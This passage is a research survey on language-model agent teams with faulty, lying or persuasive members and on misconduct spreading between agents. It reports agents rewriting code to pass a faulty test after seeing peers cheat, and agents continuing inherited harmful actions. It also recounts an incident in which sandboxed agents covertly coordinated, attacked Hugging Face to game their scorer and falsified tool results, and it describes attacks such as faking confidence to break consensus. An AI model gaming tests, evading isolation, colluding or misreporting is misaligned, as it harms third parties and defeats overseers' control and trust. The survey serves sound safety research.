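A team trained against simulated traitors may learn to treat any odd behaviour as treachery. This is most worrying in ad hoc teamwork, where every partner is a stranger. *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly, 2022) proposes a research programme on the problem of adversaries in such teams but reports no experiments. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that earlier research had almost always assumed that everyone wants to cooperate. They add that an agent may need to act differently with an adversary than with an unskilled partner. To train for both, designers would have to specify how often adversaries join, how varied they are, and how the reward should account for them.

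In the punctuality example, a clumsy but honest partner might be late as often as a hostile one, even though its lifts succeed. After one late arrival, the robot would mistakenly carry alone and earn 8 when it could earn 10 with the partner.

The remedy is to include clumsy partners in training. Suppose the robot learns that 30% of all partners are clumsy, 60% are ordinary and 10% are hostile. If clumsy and hostile partners are late half the time and ordinary ones 10% of the time, the chance that a late partner is hostile is

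0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.19,

down from 0.36 in the earlier example and below the threshold of 0.25, so the robot keeps lifting with its partner. But it will also take longer to recognise a real traitor.

None of the experiments in this section measured this kind of distrust. In the tests without an attacker, each team played with the teammates it had trained with, whose honest behavior was already familiar. A team could win 99% of those battles and still distrust an honest stranger. Tests with disabled or randomly acting members come closer, but they show only that a team can manage without useful help from a member, not whether it would accept help given in an unfamiliar way. Ma and colleagues tested ELIGN with partners from other training runs. That test would answer the question if researchers gave the same partners to a team with adversarial training and a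 team without it.

Distrust may not be inevitable. Lee and colleagues mention that Yan and colleagues (2023) and Kang and colleagues (2026) used adversarial methods to help AI agents coordinate with people they had never met. Agents may also learn patience from attackers that strike only occasionally, as the ROMANCE team did when it waited for its missing unit.

### What the honest agents keep from their attackers

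Adversarial training is an attack during training that the engineers control. Testing the finished team without an attacker shows whether the effects of that attack persist. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, training against a single attacker lowered the win rate in such tests by 8 points. Training against varied or limited attackers caused no such loss on average, and the teams in Lee and colleagues' experiments did slightly better than teams trained without attackers.

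The lasting loss may come partly from how the learners credit outcomes to actions. In the models behind ROMANCE and the interaction-breaking method, the algorithm credits the outcome to the action an agent chose, even when the attacker replaced it. If a medic chooses to heal but the attacker forces it to walk away, and the battle goes badly, the estimated value of healing falls. The lower estimate is accurate while attacks continue but too low once they stop. MARTA's published algorithm records the action the faulty agent actually took, so its learners can discover that walking away was the mistake.

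Neither kind of record gives the honest agents a reason to adopt the attacker's goal, because they still receive the team's reward and harmful actions earn less of it. This is an inference from the training design, and none of these studies tested it. They report returns, win rates, collisions and captures, but not how often the honest agents act harmfully. For example, Lee and colleagues' marines spent much of their training being forced to retreat. Nobody has reported whether they retreat more often than ordinary marines when no one is attacking, and they could do so modestly more often while still winning 99% of the time.

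## Experiments on language-model teams with wrong or lying members

Teams of language-model agents rarely go through this kind of training. Their weights usually stay fixed, and each member adapts only through the text it reads, so a false message normally loses its influence when the program running the team clears that text. In a typical debate, the program sends one question to several copies of a model. It then pastes each copy's answer into the others' prompts and asks each copy to reconsider. After a few rounds, it takes a vote or passes the answers to another copy that acts as judge.

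The induced loss in such a team comes from members that abandon a correct answer or let through an error they could have caught. Most experiments measure the drop in the share of tasks the team gets right, which combines this loss with the loss of a useful worker.

### One faulty member in teams of different shapes

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, planted one faulty member in each of six existing team designs, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They created the faulty member in two ways. AutoTransform rewrites a member's instructions so that it keeps doing its job but introduces errors that are hard to notice. AutoInject leaves the member unchanged and alters its messages before the others receive them. By default, it replaces a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message with wrong ones. The other members did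 not know that anything was wrong.

The experiments compared three team structures. In a linear team, work passes one way, such as from an analyst to a coder to a tester. In a flat team, everyone talks to everyone. In a hierarchy, one member oversees others who talk among themselves, such as a judge overseeing two debaters. Averaged over coding, arithmetic, translation and judging text, performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchies, 10.5% in the flat teams and 23.7% in the linear teams. This ranking held for both models and both kinds of fault. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for the hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, so the ranking is more dependable than the size of the gap.

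Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' advantage to a top member who sees several versions of the same work. In the linear teams, the faulty coder was the only coder, so the advantage may come more from having a second version than from having a leader. A chain with two coders might have done as well as a hierarchy, but the experiment did not include one. The faulty member's position also mattered. In one linear software team, the coding score was 26.8 when the engineer was faulty and 22.0 when the product manager, who hands out the work, was faulty.

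Performance fell most on coding, by 22.6%, compared with 4.7% on translation. A single error can break a program but barely changes a translation score. Logic errors did more damage than syntax errors, which are easier to spot. In one example, a team found a bug in some code but accepted the same code when it included a comment saying the bug had been corrected. A few teams did better with injected errors, because an obvious mistake led another member to ask for a rewrite that also removed an older mistake that had not been injected.

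Huang and colleagues then tried two defences. The "Challenger" adds to every member's instructions the ability to question what it receives. The "Inspector" is an extra member that reads and corrects every message. In a linear coding team of three, the scores were:

| Fault | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
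| Altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The paper's headline figure, a recovery of up to 96.4% of the loss, comes from the second row, (75.0 − 43.3)/(76.2 − 43.3), and applies only to this team. The Challenger results are better evidence about the honest members, because the Challenger adds nobody to the team. On its own, it recovered 83% and 88% of the two losses. Most of the loss therefore occurred because nobody had told the other members to look for errors they were able to find.

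### Six wrong members out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that teams of seven can reach correct answers even when six members are malicious. That would be remarkable, because classical theory on Byzantine faults guarantees agreement only when fewer than a third of the members are faulty, which means at most two in a team of seven.

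However, the six members were not trying to deceive anyone. The "honest" member was GPT-4o-mini, and the "malicious" ones were GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model given the same ordinary instruction to solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues picked ten questions per task on which the weaker model tended to do worse. Even so, in the fully connected team, 62.9% of the members' arithmetic answers were correct before any discussion. The honest member can account for at most 14.3 percentage points of that, so the six "malicious" members must have been right at least 57% of the time. After discussion, the team's collective answer was right on nine out of ten questions.

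The result on the safety task, which tests how models respond to questions that may only sound dangerous, is harder to explain away. Only 27.1% of members started with an acceptable response, but the fully connected team finished with eight of ten questions right. The result depended on the network. In a star network, where all messages pass through one central member, the team got nine questions right when the strong model was at the centre and one when a weak model was.

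The paper's best results come from a confidence rule. Each member adopts the answer of any neighbour that is more confident than itself, and the team then picks the answer with the highest average confidence. Members state their own confidence in one version, while in the other a trained classifier estimates it from the model's internal activity, which requires access to the internals of every member, including the hostile ones. With the classifier, the team answered every question correctly in every network. The team can be right even when few members hold the right answer, because the number of members supporting an answer matters only in a tie. In the star network with a weak centre, only two members in seven ended up with the right answer, but the team still scored 100%.

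Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*. They asked four small open models 2,500 multiple-choice questions, showed each model the answers of six simulated peers without any reasons, and asked again. Models abandoned a right answer 15.6% of the time when the peers were split and 62.9% of the time when all six agreed on the same wrong answer. Models corrected a wrong answer 32.7% of the time when the peers were split and 51.5% of the time when all six were right. Compared with split peers, unanimous peers therefore raised the rate of abandoning right answers by 47 percentage points and the rate of correcting wrong ones by 19.

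Part of that asymmetry comes from comparing both conditions with split peers, three of whom backed the right answer while the other three each backed a different wrong one. Making all six right added three supporters to an answer that already led, while making all six wrong took an answer from at most one supporter to six. The questions that a model first gets wrong are also probably harder, as Qu and colleagues point out. In addition, the average covers models that behaved very differently. Under unanimous pressure, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its right answers and corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones, so it almost always adopted its peers' answer. Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4% of its right answers and corrected 5.0% of its wrong ones.

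The two studies differ in nearly everything that matters:

| | Zheng and colleagues | Qu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong members | A weaker model doing its best | Scripted peers that all chose the same wrong option |
| The task | Ten arithmetic and ten safety questions | 2,500 multiple-choice questions |
| Reasons for the answers | The arithmetic prompt asked for step-by-step working | None |
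| What counts as success | The team's collective answer | One model's own final answer |

These findings don't conflict. A capable member can often persuade weaker teammates who make honest mistakes that differ from one another, especially when anyone can check the calculation. The same member may give in when six teammates insist on the same wrong answer and offer nothing to check. Zheng and colleagues' result is about tolerance of incompetent teammates and provides little evidence about how well a capable member would cope with malicious ones.

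Qu and colleagues also tested whether more thinking helps. Asking the models to reason step by step cut harmful changes from 63.9% to 36.5% when peers were unanimously wrong, but it also made the models less likely to accept a correction. Asking them to reflect before finalising their answer cut harmful changes to 41.2%, but it also lowered corrections from 52.7% to 33.4% when peers were unanimously right.

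### Who is believed

The identity of the peers also affects how often models adopt a wrong answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open models nine kinds of task and showed them the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers were unlabelled, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another. The unlabelled rate is far below Qu and colleagues' 62.9%, which shows how much these rates depend on the models, tasks and prompts.

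The groups could be AI systems and humans, two model families, or an arbitrary "Group Blue" and "Group Green". Models followed wrong AI peers 17.4% of the time and wrong human peers 11.8%, though the human figure was not significantly different from the baseline. They rejected outsiders most strongly when the groups were arbitrary colours, following wrong outsiders only 4.2% of the time. A hostile member could easily exploit this by claiming to belong to its target's group.

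One honest dissenter did not reliably reduce the model's conformity, whereas in the classic experiments on people, a single ally who gives the right answer reduces it sharply. An ally from the same group as the wrong majority made no difference. When the wrong majority was the model's own group and the ally was an outsider, the model followed the majority more often, 21.4% of the time. Most of these group effects disappeared when the models reasoned step by step, which halved the baseline conformity rate to 6.7%.

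The listener's own model also matters. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) paired seven open models on three yes-or-no tasks. When two models disagreed, one read the other's answer and explanation, then decided again. The researchers repeated each exchange ten times to measure how far the probability of each answer moved, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most pairs scored above 0.5.

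The influence scores varied about twice as much with the listener as with the speaker (standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.10). Certainty did not protect a listener from influence. On a sarcasm task, Gemma-27B gave the same answer every time for 99.95% of the texts when it worked alone, yet its average influence score as a listener was 0.89. GPT-OSS-20B, whose answers often varied on the same task, scored only 0.28. Size did not reliably help either, since small models could overturn the judgements of much larger ones. Engineers therefore have to test models in the combinations that will work together to find out whether a team is robust. The speakers in this study were sincere, so a deliberate liar might have more influence.

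### Choosing who talks to whom

If a weak model at the centre of a star can ruin a team, a better team shape should help. In *ResMAS*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) search for one automatically, given a fixed number of members and links. They train a small neural network to predict whether a team of a given shape will answer a question correctly at a given rate of failure, then use its predictions to train a language model that proposes shapes. Another model then rewrites each member's instructions, using examples in which neighbours corrected or misled that member.

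Their measure is

R = (1/F(0)) ∫₀¹ F(p) dp,

where F(p) is the team's accuracy when each member, in each round, has a probability p of giving a random answer. A team that scores 80% without failures and averages 60% over all values of p has R = 0.75. So does one that falls from 40% to 30%, because R measures what a team keeps and not how good it is. Zhou and colleagues call R resilience, but the failures continue throughout, so it is closer to robustness in the sense used here.

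On hard mathematics problems, their teams of ten members with ten links scored 0.813, while the best alternative scored 0.785. With twenty members and sixty links, the gap narrowed to 0.007, with scores of 0.853 and 0.846. The largest gains came on a chess task, where teams of ten members with twenty links scored 0.822 against 0.731. Removing either the network search or the rewritten instructions lowered the score.

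Members in this model fail at random, and none is permanently hostile. At p = 0.2, a team of ten gets about two random answers per round, usually from different members each time, and these answers seldom match. A liar would push the same wrong answer in every round and argue for it. The experiments do not show that the networks that best tolerate random failures would also limit a liar's influence.

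### Consensus rules for Byzantine members

Older theory shows that a well-designed algorithm can cope with lying members if they make up fewer than a third of the group (N ≥ 3B + 1 for B Byzantine members among N) and every member can talk to every other. Language models left to themselves fall short of this. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of models to settle on a number that none of them had any reason to prefer. Agreement was unreliable even with no hostile members, and it got worse as the groups grew. A few Byzantine members reduced agreement further, mostly through stalls and timeouts. They seldom steered the group to a corrupted value.

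Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, likewise found that groups of prompted models could fail to agree well within the 3B + 1 limit. When they added filters like those consensus learners use to trim extreme values, agreement returned in fully connected groups and improved in sparser ones. These filters rely on numerical values, so filtering written arguments would require some other way to rank messages.

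The confidence rule ranks them by how sure the sender is, and a liar can break it with a single number. Suppose six honest members are 90% confident and a hostile one claims 100%. Every honest member that hears it adopts its answer. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this attack against the version in which members state their own confidence, and proposed a replacement called Self-Anchored Consensus. It works as follows:

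1. Each member answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It reads its neighbours' answers and scores each one itself, ignoring whatever confidence the sender claims.
3. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
4. It answers again with the remaining answers in view, and the process repeats.

In fully connected teams of seven, the accuracy of the strong honest members before and after discussion was:

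| Task and strong model | Liars | Confidence rule | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition maths, GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Common-sense questions, GPT-5 | 1 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025 maths, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025 maths, GPT-5.6-sol | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

So a rule that had appeared to survive six malicious members in seven collapsed in front of one that lied about its confidence.

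The replacement assumes that no reliable member has more than F unreliable neighbours, counting both those who are wrong and those who lie. In these tests F was 3, which left four strong honest members out of seven. The network must also be well enough connected that discarding F neighbours does not split it. Under these conditions, Lee and colleagues prove that every answer a member keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable member. But the member assigns those scores itself, so the guarantee does little to ensure good answers if it cannot tell a good solution from a bad one. With seven members and six rounds, the method also takes 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91 model calls, compared with seven if each member answers once.

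In the last row of the table, all four honest members had every problem right at the start, so a majority vote with no discussion would have scored 100%. Talking to the liars, even through a good filter, lowered their score by nearly 7 points. In *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together*, a survey of 197 works on the security of language-model teams, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask for more comparisons of this sort, which remove the interaction to see whether it caused the failure.

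They also warn that a tolerated fraction of hostile members means little without a definition of who counts as a member. Under the 3B + 1 limit, a team of seven can tolerate two hostile members. If each of those two can launch one helper, the team has four hostile members out of nine, but the limit for nine is still two.

### Trained insiders

The liars in these tests were crude, but in *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a model trained to be the hostile member. In debates among three honest members and one such insider, a ratio within the classical limit, the honest members' accuracy fell from 68.9% to 25.4%. An untrained model in the same position lowered it only to 61.0%. A monitoring model that read the transcripts identified the insider in 13% of debates and wrongly accused a member in 20.5% of debates that had no insider.

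Three consensus filters gave partial protection. Accuracy under attack was 46.1% with a trimming filter, 36.8% with Self-Anchored Consensus and 32.3% with the confidence rule. Self-Anchored Consensus recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy, probably because it relies on each member's own judgement of an argument, and a persuasive insider corrupts that judgement. In a separate game where the honest members had to agree on a position, Self-Anchored Consensus also lowered their rate of agreement from 46% to 25% with no insider present.

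Changing the honest members' weights worked much better. Ju and colleagues trained them on recorded attacks to prefer the answers they had given when nobody was attacking. These members scored 68.8% with the insider present and 71.3% without it, and they also resisted a persuader from earlier research. The training favours consistency over correctness, so it could make a member keep a wrong answer, though the score without an attack gives no evidence of this. The insider had not trained against the retrained members, so a new one trained to beat them might still succeed, as happened with Gleave and colleagues' robots.

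## Experiments and incident reports on misconduct spreading between language-model agents

Several experiments from 2026 test whether an agent that follows the rules when it works alone will break them after contact with a teammate that breaks them. This is worse than adopting a teammate's wrong answer, which an agent may do while still trying to solve the problem honestly.

### Cheating after a teammate's cheat

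Vaid's study of cheating is the largest, with 17 experiments on 20,111 agents from six commercial models. Vaid preregistered the predictions and analysis for every experiment. One model, gpt-5.6-luna, supplied four-fifths of the agents, so the more detailed results mostly describe that model.

Each programming problem came with one faulty test, which expected a wrong value. The instructions forbade altering the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the test. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong value for that test's input.

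Cheating was rare among agents working alone (7%) and almost universal after a teammate's accepted cheat (94%). The better-controlled tests, in which Vaid planted the record, showed the same effect in other models. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials with an accepted cheat in view. However, Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

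### Permission, method or imitation

An accepted cheat could influence an agent by suggesting that cheating is allowed, or by showing it a method that works. The agent might also just do whatever its teammates do. Vaid changed the contents of the record to separate these explanations. The cheating rates for gpt-5.6-luna were:

| | No sign that cheats are accepted | Signs that cheats are accepted |
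|---|---|---|
| No cheat in view | 6% | 44% |
| Teammate's cheat in view | 64% | 96% |

The four rates come from three experiments, so the exact differences between them are uncertain, but they are large. In the top right cell, agents saw no cheat, but reading a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests led nearly half of them to cheat. In the bottom left cell, agents saw a cheat that nobody had approved, and nearly two-thirds cheated. Permission and seeing how to cheat both seem to matter, and almost all agents cheated when they had both.

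Other results support each explanation. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents read one added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, although they could still see the method. Agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated 14% of the time, compared with 0% for agents with an empty record. The first group had no cheat to copy, but had learned that honest code would fail.

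Imitation of teammates explains less of the cheating. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code. In another, all 84 agents cheated when Vaid presented a cheat as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 did when Vaid presented it as the agent's own earlier attempt. A chat message from the cheater recommending the trick made no difference.

Some agents may also have misunderstood the task, taking an accepted cheat as evidence that the user wanted the odd value. A note saying that the test was known to be faulty roughly halved copying in two models, to 44% for gpt-4.1 and 32% for gpt-5.6-terra. For gpt-5.6-luna, copying fell only from 95% to 81%. An agent that already knew the test was wrong would have learned little from the note, though the note may also have reminded it of the rule.

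Vaid used a detector trained on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, to look for signs that the model treated cheating as permitted. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating is allowed), agents scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat unlabelled. The confidence intervals overlap, so the result only weakly supports the permission explanation.

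### Rejections, warnings and networks

Cheats spread even after they were rejected. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. Rejection withdraws permission for a cheat, but other agents can still see how it was done. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would work better.

Warnings helped most before the record showed the cheat as accepted. After an honest agent posted a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled, and 82% if the record showed it as accepted. A second warning reduced cheating further. In an unlabelled record with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when an honest agent put a note about the fault in the record, above its own code, the note barely reduced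 cheating.

Vaid tested whether cheating would spread from one agent in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

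### Drift in social dilemmas

Contact with a hostile agent can also change how a model describes its own values. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, had groups of three agents play games in which each player gains by exploiting the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. In their prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate earn 3 each, two who defect earn 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. In each of five rounds, the agents talked and then chose their moves.

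The default agent's system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of its context, described it only as a competitive game player. In one setting all three players had this prompt. In the other, the default agent played with a benevolent agent and a malicious one, whose prompt told it to win by any means and to lie if necessary. Before and after each game, the researchers gave the default agent yes-or-no questions about 12 traits. Four of these were antisocial, such as believing that the ends justify the means. The average changes in the four antisocial scores, in percentage points, were:

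| Model | Three default players | With a malicious and a benevolent player | Same, system prompt repeated | Same, prompt repeated and good traits reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +11 | +35 | +42 | +10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +23 | +34 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −8 | −7 | +9 | −16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +2 | +3 | +1 |

Llama and DeepSeek drifted even when no player was malicious, so competition alone had some effect. Adding a malicious player made the drift much worse in Llama and somewhat worse in DeepSeek. The malicious player's effect may be even larger than the table suggests, because the benevolent player probably had the opposite influence. The other two models behaved almost the same whichever players they were with.

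Repeating the system prompt before every turn made matters worse. Chang and colleagues explain that models pay less attention to the system prompt as a conversation grows, and a reminder might restore that attention. But the prompt mentions only competitiveness, while the model's kinder tendencies come from its training, so each reminder strengthens only the competitive side.

Their alternative, steering with implicit traits, states those tendencies explicitly. Before the game, the researchers find the traits for which the model agrees with at least 85% of the statements. During the game, they add one or more of those statements after the repeated prompt, such as one about treating people with kindness and respect. This nearly eliminated the antisocial drift in DeepSeek and reduced it to 10 points in Llama.

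The table may overstate the benefit, however, because the reinforcing statements come from the same collection as the test questions and are still in the agent's context when it answers. A model that has just read that it values kindness will probably give that answer in a questionnaire. The evidence of drift has a similar weakness, since a model that has just played a ruthless game and agrees that the ends justify the means may be describing its role in the game. A count of how often the agents defected would have been better evidence of changed conduct.

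### Continuing a harmful course

An agent that takes over unfinished work may inherit a harmful plan along with it. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested this in 20 simulated workplaces, with tasks such as releasing software, approving refunds and handling medical information. They tested each model in three ways. It received a legitimate task, a direct request to do something prohibited, or a history in which another model had accepted the same request, inspected the system and prepared the harmful action without carrying it out. In the last case, the only new instruction was to continue. The share of tasks in which the model carried out the harmful action was:

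| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Inherited harmful course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| glm-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The last two columns are the fairest comparison, because the inherited history also contains the harmful request. For three of the models, seeing the work already under way added 30 to 45 percentage points. Qwen obeyed most direct requests anyway, so its figures are weak evidence of a predecessor's influence. Each model attempted each task only once, so even the 0% figures are imprecise. A model that misbehaves on none of 20 legitimate tasks could still have a true rate as high as 14%.

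The prepared action seems to have mattered more than the reasoning before it. When Wu and colleagues cut the history short, deepseek-v4-flash did no harm in 60 attempts, but it stalled or ran out of time instead of completing any of the tasks safely. With glm-5.3-flash, all six harmful outcomes came from the 22 shortened histories that ended in a complete tool call, and none came from the 38 that broke off in the middle of reasoning or ordinary text.

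The researchers use a model from epidemiology to explain how rare misconduct could become widespread. If an agent that has gone wrong passes its course to d others before someone stops it, and each continues with probability q, it produces on average

R₀ = d · q

new cases. Misconduct can keep growing if R₀ is above 1 and dies out if it is below. With q at 0.4, three recipients give 1.2 and two give 0.8. This is only an illustration, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading R₀ directly off their benchmark. They wrote the harmful histories with a model modified to refuse less, and no agent in the experiment passed anything on. The set-up also presented the history as the agent's own past, so it does not show whether an agent would trust a plan that it knew came from somebody else.

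### Agents that refuse to help defectors

Agents do not always copy partners who misbehave. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied self-interested agents that could warn one another about uncooperative partners. Its method, ALIGN, is unrelated to ELIGN. In the paper's simplest game, one agent can give up an amount c so that another gains a larger amount b. The two never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour, but it can broadcast a message about how the donor behaved.

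Suppose everyone helps only those who have never refused. An agent that refuses saves c now, but it is the recipient in the next round and loses b when its next partner turns it down. With the discount factor γ, helping pays if

γb ≥ c.

If help costs 1 and is worth 5, γ need only be 0.2. This condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because everyone refusing to help is also an equilibrium. In practice, gossip raised cooperation from 0% to 98% for o4-mini and from 8% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

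Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that always refused to help and never sent messages. The others helped it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated, while the population as a whole continued to cooperate. In another test, two colluding agents refused to help, praised each other and spread false complaints about everyone else. With most of the models, the honest agents still earned more than the colluders, because they checked the gossip against their own experience.

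Someone who only counted refusals in these groups could mistake this response for contagion, because an agent that refuses to help a known defector makes the same move as the defector, but for the opposite reason. An experimenter has to check how the agent treats honest partners to tell the two apart. The agents also held back from defecting out of self-interest. When they knew which round would be the last, so that a good reputation would eventually be worthless, the reasoning models mostly refused to help, even when agents could gossip.

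### Spreading cooperation

If bad conduct spreads between agents, good conduct might too. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to argue for cooperation and placed it in a team with four copies without that training. Over ten rounds, the team debated and voted on whether to cooperate with a rival team. The one trained model raised its team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%.

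The seed also votes, so some of this rise could occur without any change in its teammates. In runs where the seed could state its vote but not argue for it, cooperation reached only 38%, so about 24 of the 37 points came from its arguments. The effect varied with the game's story. In a second set of runs, one seed raised cooperation from 38% to 80% when the teams were dividing up computer chips, but only from 32% to 36% when they were in a trade dispute.

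Hsing and colleagues also used the same method to train a seed to argue for defection. When they put it among untrained Llama models, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%. This is the closest of their tests to a malicious teammate. They do not report what a silent version of this seed would have done, so how much of the fall came from persuasion is unknown.

They also tested for carry-over by replacing the cooperative seed once a team was cooperating reliably. In teams with one seed, cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3%, still far above the 24.8% in teams that had never had one. But the test included only teams that had already reached high cooperation, which may have been more cooperative than average from the start. The remaining members could also see the outcome of the previous round. The researchers acknowledge that a clean test would start a new game.

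### Teams that behave worse with no malicious member

A team can behave worse than a single agent even if every member means well. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to one agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. One job was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but no program could do both.

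For all five models tested, the team's program caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's behaviour on its own, or in a team on another task, was therefore a poor predictor of how its teams would behave.

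The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer kept to its own module, so teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program on real data. They were also less likely to try to fix the problem when they found patients at risk. Averaged over the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team, but 4 points higher after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained much less of the gap in the recommender task.

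Reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead (a programmer with authority to change any part of the program).

This result suggests that experiments on malicious teammates should use an honest team of the same size and structure as the baseline. If an experimenter instead compares a lone agent with a team that contains a malicious member, some of the decline may come from the division of labour. Vaid's empty records, the all-default games of Chang and colleagues and the teams without seeds of Hsing and colleagues all serve as such baselines. However, Srinivasan and colleagues gave the agents conflicting goals, so a lower safety score partly reflects a different trade-off. The gap may be smaller in jobs where safety does not conflict with other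 goals.

### The July 2026 incident

The largest known case outside an experiment began in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety laboratory Redwood Research report that about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

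Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete by permitted means, and they were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

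Several details suggest that the agents influenced one another. The share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent announced a breakthrough, and newcomers joined soon after finding the board. Investigators chose 30 agents at random and traced assignments that 9 of them had received to a single coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores because the results would help the others.

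But the incident had no control group. Nearly all the agents involved ran on one of two models and had similar tasks, so many of them might have misbehaved without any contact. The agents that found the board were often already looking for ways to cheat, so they were not well behaved before contact. The investigators examined only agents that had used the board, so the figure of 700 out of 1,200 does not show how often agents with the same tasks would have attacked anyone if they had never met. A useful comparison would be to rerun the same tasks with agents that could not communicate.

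The records were also imperfect, because about 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had deliberately falsified, though only in small tests. There was so much data that the investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, and the investigators warn that its summaries may have been too charitable.

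### Conduct held in context and conduct trained into weights

In all the experiments above, the agents exposed to a badly behaved agent had fixed weights, so anything they picked up should last only while the text they had read remained in their context. Vaid's agents fit this pattern. After seeing a cheat accepted, they often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but the habit mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

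Stored text can still remain after the agent that wrote it is gone. In the July incident, the agent that started the message board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then organised hundreds of others. Deleting the first agent at that point would have changed little, because its plans were already on the board. To remove this kind of misconduct, engineers have to clean up shared files and messages as well as the agents' own contexts.

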